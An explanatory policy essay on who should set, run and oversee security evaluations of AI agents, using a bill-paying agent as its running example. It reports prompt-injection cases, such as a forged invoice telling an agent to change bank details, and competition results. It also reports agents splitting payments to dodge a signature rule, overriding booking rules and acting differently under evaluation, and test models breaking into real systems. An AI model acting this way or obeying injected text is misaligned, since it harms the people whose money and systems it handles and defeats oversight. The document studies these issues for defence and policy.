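# Who should set and oversee the security evaluation of AI systems

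## What a security evaluation is and which decisions someone has to make about it

A security evaluation of an AI system is a structured test or review of the system's ability to attack, its resistance to attack, or its adherence to the limits its users have set. AI developers evaluate their models before release. Government institutes in several countries do similar work, as do private firms that developers hire. People disagree about who should do which part. In the United States alone, there were state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for outside assessment in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys them and cautions that it is still very hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what its makers intend.

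Suppose a company has an AI agent read the mailbox where suppliers send their bills and pay those bills. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, memory and permissions so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The model here is a large language model that the company rents from a developer. The tools are the mail program and a connection to the bank, and the permissions set which accounts the agent may pay and up to what amount.

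Security agencies already worry about agents of this kind. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. Its owner reviews its permissions only once, at installation. Later, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. The logs look normal because every step is recorded under the name of a trusted agent.

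### Four questions under one name

Four people at that company could each ask for a "security evaluation" and want four different pieces of work.

One kind of security evaluation tests whether the model can help an attacker. For example, a criminal who rents the model could use it to find security flaws in someone's payment software. Testers often give the model a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They can also run a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only a search engine.

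Either way, the tester wants to see the model at its strongest. Government testers from nine countries and the European Union explain how to do this in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). They call the work capability elicitation and warn that an evaluator who skips it may badly misjudge what a model can do. For the same reason, testers usually run the model without its safeguards, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes as standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations. A high score is a warning, although a security team would want the same skill for finding flaws in its own systems.

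Another evaluation tests whether an outsider can hijack the agent. Attackers usually do this by prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. For example, a forged invoice might include small print telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 such attempts against 13 leading models.

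One of the 41 scenarios resembles the case of the invoices agent. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a spoofed marketing message in the inbox contains instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply. Contestants made 8,648 successful attacks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is dated.

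The half-percent success rate is per attempt, and anyone can email a company as often as they like. If attempts were independent, someone with a one-in-200 chance each time would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. However, the contestants had an easier task than a real attacker would, because they could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's replies.

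A third colleague asks whether the agent stays within its authority when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a manager tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and any payment above $5,000 needs a signature. The agent splits a $12,000 bill into three payments of $4,000. The supplier and the debt are real, but the agent has bypassed the signature requirement, which was the one control the company cared about.

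In a similar case in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to a news report cited by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the removal. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a given way. It is hard to do well because agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes. It also depends on the company having written down what the agent may do, because without the rule about signatures, an evaluator would have no basis for treating the three payments of 4,000 as a violation.

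The last question is whether the developer protects its model weights and its systems. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so a thief who copies them can run the model without any safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts such theft under information security, together with theft of customer data and sabotage of the model. The invoices company has a direct stake in this if its suppliers' emails pass through the developer's servers. Someone has to look at access controls and logs and talk to staff, because sending prompts to the agent can't answer the question.

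Even careful writers confuse these questions. Brundage and colleagues list misuse, unintended behaviour and information security as separate risks, but their glossary entry for "security" covers both the theft of weights and the hijacking of an AI system. An answer to one question is a poor guide to the others. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted injection, and the most easily hijacked model they tested was also highly capable. The questions also need different test set-ups. Testers switch the safeguards off to measure attack skill, but to find out whether a forged invoice will fool a particular company's agent they have to leave the defences on, because otherwise the result describes an agent that nobody uses.

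### From a test to a certificate

Most of the terms for this work come from older industries. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a test as finding out one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. For example, a tester might send the invoices agent 500 forged bills and count how many it pays. If it pays six, that count is the whole result, and the test does not include a judgment about whether six is few enough.

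If the tester keeps the 500 bills and the scoring rule unchanged so that other people can run them against other agents, the set becomes a benchmark. The agent's score on it is 98.8%, but there is still no pass mark. The value of the score also depends on the quality of the bills. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to say precisely what a benchmark measures and why its tasks represent the real ones, and to watch for contamination, where a model scores higher than it would on new questions because the benchmark's questions were in its training data.

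Attackers read the literature, which makes security harder to evaluate. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences whose makers had reported a 0% attack success rate, but which newer, adaptive attacks easily bypassed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests AI models, likewise concluded from its early hijacking experiments that evaluations should adapt, because new attacks can expose weaknesses in a system that withstands known ones. When it announced its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI acknowledged that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

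A standard is an agreed document that sets out what a system or company must do or achieve. For this agent, it might require that no email, whatever its content, can cause a payment to an account that isn't on the approved list. A standard gives no assurance about what it leaves out. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the electrical safety of the cord doesn't cover the heating element. Likewise, the agent that splits payments would pass a standard on forged invoices.

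An audit systematically checks claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. For example, the seller of an AI agent may claim that a human approves every payment above 5,000 dollars. An auditor would examine the payment records, find out who can change the limit, and ask the approvers what they look at before approving a payment. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and an audit may require both.

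Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. When the seller makes that statement about its own product, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. A certificate can also cover how an organisation works rather than any one product. Certificates under the information-security standard ISO 27001 are of this type, so a developer could hold one even if its model accepted forged invoices as genuine.

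Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing, auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial. It can be given to the laboratory that sent the forged bills, but not to the agent.

This vocabulary is settled for water pipes and electrical goods but still changing for AI. In August 2026 NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and asked the public, among other things, how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

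Assessments also differ by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that supplies the thing being assessed, a second-party assessment by a buyer or user, and a third-party assessment by someone independent of both. These roles are obvious for a coffee pot but less so for the invoices agent, which has a longer supply chain. If the company builds the agent itself on a rented model, its tests of the agent are first-party, but its tests of the underlying model are second-party. An outside laboratory's tests of either would be third-party.

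A third party is defined by its position, which does not guarantee good conduct. When ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, revised the vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps use, it added separate entries for "impartiality" and "independence".

### Five jobs

Whatever the arrangement, somebody has to do five things, or leave them undone:

1. Set the criteria: which forged invoices count, what the agent must not do, how many failures are too many.
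2. Run the test.
3. Check the tester: confirm that the laboratory was competent, that the set-up was what it claimed to be, and that it counted correctly.
4. Decide what follows from the result, such as a repair, a lower payment limit, a delayed release or nothing.
5. Decide what is published, and to whom the rest goes.

In the prompt-injection competition, for example, Gray Swan, a company that hosts such contests, ran the test. It designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, and all four companies had models in the test. Setting the criteria involved judgement. An automated judge scored how well each attack stayed hidden, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold of 7 was based on experience with earlier contests.

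Someone had to decide who would receive which results. Each partner laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI and CAISI received everything. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks that worked on an open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models. This was a sensible way to avoid handing out working attacks on closed models, but it also means that outsiders cannot recount the full results. The research competition did not require anyone to act on the 8.5% rate, so developers and their customers could decide for themselves how to interpret it and whether to respond.

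When one body does two of the jobs, it can miss in the second an error it made in the first. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed such an error in capture-the-flag exercises it ran with Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was online. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between itself and a testing partner. Three models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

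A score in a capture-the-flag exercise records whether the model found the flag but not whose computer it entered on the way, so the scores alone would not have revealed the fault. Anthropic found it by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other laboratories to do the same.

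The partners who ran the exercises thus relied on their own understanding that the network was sealed. A separate checker might still have missed the mistake, but someone whose only task was to confirm that it was sealed would have tried to reach the internet from inside before the first run, rather than take either partner's word for it. Anthropic has since engaged METR, an outside evaluation organisation, to investigate.

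Six kinds of body could do the five jobs. Developers train the models, hold the weights and logs, and already test their own systems. Standards bodies such as ISO bring companies, officials and experts together to agree on documents that others can apply. Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI employ technical staff who test advanced models for the state. Private auditors and testing firms, some of them non-profit, examine systems and companies under contract. Industry bodies are associations that companies fund. Some, known as self-regulatory organisations, set and enforce rules for their members, usually under a state regulator. Regulators have legal powers, which may include requiring an evaluation, seeing its results and penalising a company that fails to act on them.

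## Who writes the standards

Before a laboratory can test whether a forged invoice fools the payment agent, someone has to write down what the agent must not do. In most industries a committee does this, and several committees are now working on AI. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write international standards, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write European ones. In the United States, NIST publishes guidelines, and OWASP, an open community of software security volunteers, publishes lists of common risks that anyone can download. So far, few of their documents on AI give a tester grounds to fail a system.

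### How a committee makes a standard

When a national standards body proposes an international standard, for example for AI agents that make payments, ISO first puts the proposal to a vote of the countries on the relevant committee. At least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group, which writes successive drafts. They serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries, although many work for companies that the standard will affect. When the group is satisfied, the committee's member countries comment on a committee draft, and the group revises it until the countries reach consensus. ISO then sends a draft international standard to all its member bodies, which gather comments in their own countries and vote.

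The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second condition also counts the votes of countries that stayed out of the drafting. If 30 participating members vote 23 to 7 for the payments standard, their votes alone satisfy both conditions. But if ten other countries vote six to four in favour, 11 of the 40 votes are negative, which is more than a quarter, and the draft goes back to the committee. A draft that passes goes to a final yes-or-no vote under the same thresholds. Other bodies, such as the British BSI and the engineers' association IEEE, differ in the details, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six broad stages that they all share.

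Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course in standards work, allows 24 months to reach the draft international standard and up to 36 months in all. Ballots and translation take less than a year of that, and drafting and argument take the rest.

ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on security threats to AI systems, took longer. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), a project page of the German standards body, gives the dates of the project's start and the draft standard. Genorma's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC CD 27090*, gives the date when comments on the committee draft closed. The last two dates come from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* and *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

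| Step | Date | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 15 September 2022 | 0 |
| Comments on the committee draft close | 21 March 2024 | 18 |
| Draft international standard | April 2025 | 31 |
| Final draft | 12 March 2026 | 42 |
| Publication | 14 October 2026 | 49 |

The project began about eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ran 13 months over its three-year allowance. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a post on a website for security practitioners, attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. Changing the text will also take time, because ISO can go up to five years between reviews of a standard and member countries must vote on any revision.

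ISO/IEC 27090 has no pass mark. Its stated aim is to inform organisations about the possible consequences of attacks on AI systems and about how to detect and mitigate those attacks. According to ISO27001security, it is mainly about deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. An AI agent that split a $12,000 bill into three to avoid a signature rule, with no attacker involved, would be at best a marginal case for the standard.

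NIST can move faster because it doesn't put its documents to a vote. It publishes a draft or a set of questions, takes comments from anyone, and then decides on the final text itself.

### Certifying the office, not the agent

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management-system standard from December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks, choose controls, check whether they work and correct what fails. An outside body can certify that the organisation does these things.

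Suppose the company selling the invoice agent applies for a certificate. It shows the auditor a risk register that lists forged invoices and names the manager responsible for that risk. It also shows a plan to send the agent 500 forged invoices every quarter, the record of the last test, in which the agent paid six, and a signed decision to accept that rate for now. Everything is in order, and it could still be in order if the agent had paid 60 and the manager had recorded the number and signed a plan to reduce it. The company chose both the test and how many failures to tolerate. Next month the developer may replace the underlying model, and the agent may then behave quite differently even though the management system hasn't changed.

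The certificate still has some value. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, the procurement agent had broad permissions that nobody reviewed after installation, and a working management system should catch that. But a buyer who wants to know whether the agent will accept a forged bill has to ask for other evidence.

The buyer needs a standard that sets a measurable result. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of model weights. A requirement to "adequately protect" the weights gives an auditor nothing to check, so the paper calls for standards that specify encryption, access controls and network separation with measurable properties. For monitoring, it calls for stated detection times and false-alarm rates.

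It is hard to set a measurable result for an agent's behaviour. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup of comments sent to NIST, reports that Princeton researchers consider 99.9% to 99.999% reliability necessary for critical infrastructure. The invoices agent, at 98.8%, is well short of both. By a common rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the seller repairs the agent and it then pays none of the 500 forged bills, that shows only that its failure rate is below 0.6%. It would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to support 99.9%, and about 300,000 to support 99.999%. Even then, the figure holds only if the test bills resemble the ones criminals send, and criminals can send different ones.

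Committees can be stricter where the safeguard is ordinary software. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, points out in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that the model in an agent is often non-deterministic. The same agent may refuse a bill on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. A rule in the bank connection that rejects any account not on the approved list gives the same result every time. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Forum, the search company Perplexity and the security firms Elastic and CrowdStrike all told NIST that an agent needs at least one deterministic layer outside the model. Other commenters cited adaptive attacks that got past defences against injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. A tester can check the rule by reading the code, finding out who can edit the list, and trying to pay an account that isn't on it.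 A standard could therefore require the rule before anyone solves prompt injection.

### Europe's standards and OWASP's lists

European standards can carry legal weight that ISO standards lack. When the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to accompany a law, and then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This makes the committee's wording far more valuable to companies than ordinary guidance, and more contentious.

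In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act on ten subjects, including cybersecurity, by April 2025. Their joint committee missed the deadline. Its first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, on quality management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18286 covers how a company runs itself, but the committee wrote it to fit the Act's requirements instead of adopting the ISO standard.

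ETSI, which began as a telecommunications standards body, was quicker. In April 2025 it published TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems based on a British government code of practice, and it has since turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements include security testing by developers before release, but they set no limit on how many failures are acceptable.

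OWASP is less formal than any of these bodies. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists the risks that its contributors consider most serious, and Wallsten and Oh Lam found it among the frameworks that commenters cited to NIST. Volunteers can rewrite the list in months because no national body has to ratify it. The list is useful to engineers who want to know which risks to worry about. But a company can't pass or fail it, so buyers learn very little when a company calls itself "OWASP-aligned".

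### What CAISI asked, and who answered

The US government has chosen to support standards that industry writes. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, traces the choice to the summer of 2025, when the administration gave CAISI its present name. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said then that NIST should turn from risk evaluations to standards and measurement, and that standardised evaluations would come later.

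CAISI began its work on agents with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January and open for comment until 9 March. The request covered only agents whose actions change something outside themselves, and it excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Its questions were about hijacked agents, models with hidden backdoors, and models that nobody has tampered with but that still do damage in pursuit of a goal, a group that includes the bill-splitting agent.

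The request has 24 questions under five headings: threats, security practices, assessment, limits on where agents operate, and everything else. CAISI marked nine as priorities for people short of time. One of the nine is how someone could assess the security of a particular agent, since not every threat applies to every system, but none of the 24 is about who should do the assessing. In a question outside the priority list, CAISI asks what documents a model's developer should pass on to the companies that build agents with it, and which disclosures might create new weaknesses.

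On 17 February, with the comment period still open, CAISI launched a larger programme that would draw on the answers. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led agent standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, while industry writes the standards. NIST also promises security evaluations that would inform protocol design and help consumers compare products. A separate paper on agent identity was open for comment until 2 April, and CAISI planned to hold sessions with particular industries from that month.

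More than 930 organisations and individuals answered the request on security, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Wallsten and Oh Lam, who work at the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, counted over 80 of the comments as substantive. The filings they list come from model developers, banks, telecoms companies, identity vendors, defence contractors, consultancies, about a dozen trade associations and a handful of university groups. The list also includes one public regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and the Japanese national body for ISO and IEC's AI committee. It omits several commenters who wanted outside checks, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. When Wallsten and Oh Lam say that almost everyone wants something, they may therefore not be reflecting the views of those commenters.

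The commenters largely agreed on technical matters. NIST's own digest of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that familiar security principles still apply but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. The Future of Life Institute's comment, *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), is one of the most demanding, but it also asks for extensions to the existing frameworks.

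The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for guidance that is "voluntary and technology-agnostic", with worked examples that banks could use in due diligence and in meeting their existing legal duties. They also wanted material specific to finance, such as how an agent should deal securely with a counterparty. BSA, the software industry's association, argued that fixed rules suit agents poorly because agents switch between tools and don't behave the same way twice. It wanted NIST to study how to verify an agent's identity and keep a cryptographic record of what the agent may do. TechNet, another technology association, warned that early mandates could lock in security methods before anyone knows which are best.

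The security coalitions largely agreed with industry on the form of the guidance but were more worried about it going out of date. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked NIST to build on existing work, publish early and revise often, according to a summary of its comment by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The Better Identity Coalition wanted to start with identity, so that a shop or a bank can tell a customer's authorised agent from a malicious bot.

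Mallah disagreed with most of them about the starting point. He wants organisations to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone shows otherwise, and people with no commercial interest in an agent to identify its risks. The Cybersecurity Coalition's baseline is an internal assessment by the organisation that deploys the agent. That baseline fits poorly with the Coalition's own evidence that critical failures often surface within minutes when testers attack enterprise AI systems. If that is right, an outsider would need only brief access to find serious faults, and a company would have little excuse for not having looked for them.

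Mallah also wants mandatory incident reports above a certain level of capability or scale, because companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet, and nobody can see the overall pattern if they do. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also proposed incident reporting to CAISI in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as part of a technical design for overseeing agents while they run. Like Mallah, BBB National Programs supports outside checks. Its *Advancing Security and Accountability in Agentic AI Systems* recommends independent third-party accountability and measurable standards to complement government enforcement. BBB National Programs runs certification schemes and would like to run one for agents.

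### Expertise, legitimacy and reach

Supporters of leaving the criteria to consensus bodies usually give three reasons. The first is that the people who know how agents fail mostly work in industry and research, and a committee can bring them together. The second is that the standard is more legitimate when those who will have to follow it have had a say in it and no single company or government has dictated it. The third is that a standard accepted by many countries spares a company from meeting a different one in each.

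Expertise is the most persuasive of these, but it is incomplete and goes out of date. Gekker and colleagues point out that public research captures only a fraction of real attacks, and that government agencies and very large companies see far more. A committee without them will write standards for the attacks described in published papers. The 49 months spent on 27090 show how old the knowledge in a standard can be by the time it is published. Mallah concludes that guidelines fitted to today's systems will be out of date by the time they take effect.

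TechNet's fear of freezing immature techniques is reasonable. A committee that chose one defence against prompt injection in 2023 would probably regret it now. But some requirements last longer than others. "No email may cause a payment to an unapproved account" will still make sense in five years, although any particular set of forged invoices used to test it will be out of date within months. A slow committee can therefore write the lasting requirements if someone faster maintains the attacks that testers use. Mallah himself thinks that de facto standards, which NIST or its partners could draft quickly, would be nearly as useful as formal ones.

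The rules for writing standards are more legitimate than their reputation suggests. In ISO, countries vote, not companies, and votes from outside the committee can defeat a draft. NIST published the comments it received. Critics object that industry still dominates because companies have the staff and the motive to take part. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any company could capture NIST's process at present. The commenters work at many layers of the business, from models to identity to monitoring, and no layer is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework.

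That addresses the fear of one dominant firm well, but it is less reassuring if the firms want the same thing. Firms in a fragmented industry can still agree that they would rather assess themselves, and the trade associations did want voluntary guidance that prescribes as little as possible.

Wallsten and Oh Lam are more worried about what happens after NIST chooses. Several companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity, and everyone else will have to build to whichever design becomes the standard. They think making the standard voluntary offers little protection, because courts may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may demand it. They name ACT, an association of app makers, as the only commenter to raise the effect on competition directly. ACT warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut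 out small developers. TechNet made a related point when it asked for agent identification that works across systems, so that newcomers aren't locked out.

People who want stricter rules can be self-interested too. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, the testing firm involved in Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, and it discloses that its recommendations on standards and audits could enlarge Irregular's market. RAND, which employs several of the other authors, gave the disclosure to the peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would be worse than including them, since Gekker and colleagues are surely right that it is the people who have to implement a standard who can say, before publication, that a requirement won't work. A committee can manage with interested members if it also has some who would be harmed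 by a weak standard, such as the customers whose money the agent spends.

One advantage of ISO standards is their reach. ISO aims for each standard to represent a worldwide consensus, and it takes special measures to bring in developing countries. National bodies in Germany and Serbia list the same text of 27090, so a company that sells in both countries can work from one document. Governments also value this reach, because a country that wins the argument in committee spreads its preferences to the places that use the standard. NIST's aims for its agent initiative include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and American leadership in international standards bodies.

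Standards that many countries agree on are often vague. Dozens of countries can agree that organisations should understand threats to AI systems, but getting them to agree that an agent may pay no more than one forged bill in 10,000 is much harder. Defenders of flexible standards reply that a single number would make no sense, because an agent that reads a company's public website doesn't need the same protection as one that moves its money. They are right, but that is a reason to set different numbers for different uses.

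TechNet's own model is aviation, where, it told NIST, regulators set outcomes according to risk and left aircraft design to the manufacturers. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support TechNet's accompanying request. Aviation's outcomes are specific enough to show when an aircraft fails to meet them, and regulators, not manufacturers, decide what happens then. Applying this approach to AI agents would require measurable criteria, which a consensus body can write, and a separate body with the authority to enforce them.

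### More standards than ways to check them

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, finds that standards and frameworks for AI security have multiplied, but organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. Its examples are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, RAND's security levels for protecting model weights, and OWASP's guidance.

The agenda came from interviews with senior people in AI and security and a workshop of 14 participants from industry, government and civil society. Seven more experts judged how difficult each proposal would be. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. New security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important projects. Specifications for top-level red-teaming, in which a hired team attacks a company as a real adversary would,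 ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

The finding about verification is the judgement of the specialists who wrote that chapter after the ranking was done, not the result of counting standards and audits, and some of the people behind the document sell audits. Still, the documents in this section support it, since neither 27090 nor OWASP's list gives an auditor a basis for failing the invoices agent. Gekker and colleagues also cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. The survey is weaker support, because a company without such a process may never have tried to apply a standard.

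Part of the gap is a shortage of written procedures. Gekker and colleagues want audit protocols that specify which documents to request, whom to interview, how to draw samples and which technical tests to run. They also want auditors to test what a company has built as well as what it has written down. An auditor of the company selling the invoices agent, for example, would pull a random sample of payments over $5,000 and check for the signatures. Auditors in other fields do this every day, and copying them requires no scientific breakthrough.

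Reliable tools don't yet exist for detecting many attacks specific to AI, and Gekker and colleagues would rather an auditor admit this than claim to assess something nobody can measure. They also warn that companies will work towards whatever an auditor measures. If an auditor tests an agent on 500 familiar forged bills, the seller can train it on similar forgeries, and its score will improve whether or not it is any safer. They therefore want researchers to test whether two assessors of the same organisation reach the same result and whether organisations that score well go on to have fewer incidents.

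## Governments as testers

Government institutes employ people to attack AI agents and find out whether they meet a security requirement, such as that no email may cause a payment to an unapproved account. A committee can write such a requirement but has no staff to test it. The case for having governments test AI systems rests on three premises: that they have classified knowledge of how attackers work, that they answer to the public rather than to clients as testing firms do, and that they can act on a bad result, for example by delaying a release, while a private tester can only report it.

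Each premise has some truth, but the argument treats government as a single body. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs signals intelligence, holds the classified information. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has the testing agreements with developers, while the department's export-control bureau has the power to make a company withdraw a model. In the United Kingdom, AISI has testers and a good publication record but no enforcement powers.

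### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The main American arrangement is in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), usually called Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave agencies until 1 August to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers to submit their models.

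The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The Department of War acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). CAISI, the civilian unit that already tests models for the government, is part of NIST, so it has only an advisory role in designing the new test.

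The benchmark measures AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning their ability to attack. It won't show whether a forged invoice can hijack a company's payment agent, or whether the agent will split a bill to get around a rule requiring a signature.

A model above a certain threshold of skill is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. NIST is not on this list. The order's wording is ambiguous. Read strictly, it has the director determine the threshold but doesn't name the official who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both decisions.

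Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. It can first ask the government whether the model counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before that date, under agreed protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The developer and the government work together to choose the banks and power companies, which the order calls trusted partners. These partners get the model early so they can find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have an equally good tool. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such access.

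Under the text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. News reports often describe it instead as a wait before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The order does not stop a developer from declining to take part, or from releasing a model after testing shows that it is very good at breaking into computer systems. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, points to gaps that could arise if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

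Set against the five jobs that any evaluation involves, the order is detailed about the first and says little about the rest.

| Job | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Set the criteria | Treasury, NSA and CISA build the benchmark; the NSA's director determines the threshold |
| Run the test | "The Federal Government", with no agency named |
| Check the tester | Nothing |
| Decide what follows | Early access for trusted partners; no power to license or block |
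| Decide what is published | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

### An unclassified framework that nobody published

A White House official said the agencies finished on time, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the result. It may not have been quite finished. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

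The White House gave the details of its AI framework only to the companies that attended. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework is not classified, though the benchmarks and thresholds are.

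One detail that did come out is that the framework exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). 高 wrote that officials told the companies the government would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for the time being. This is backwards from a security point of view, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A test before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The government can test an open model without anyone's permission once it is out, which narrows the gap somewhat, but by then everyone else can test it too.

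On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to the president asking for the framework's release. The unusual mix of signatories included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually want less regulation. The groups argued that early access to the most powerful models gives the government the power to deny or restrict them for everyone else, and that the public should be able to see how it uses that power. They also wanted Congress to have the framework while it writes its own rules, but conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

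Their argument about competition is the hardest to answer. If only the largest companies have read the terms, a small developer has to decide whether to submit a model without knowing what it would be agreeing to. It also can't prepare for the test, while its biggest competitors have had a chance to comment on the draft. Even someone who thinks the benchmark should stay secret forever could find this unfair.

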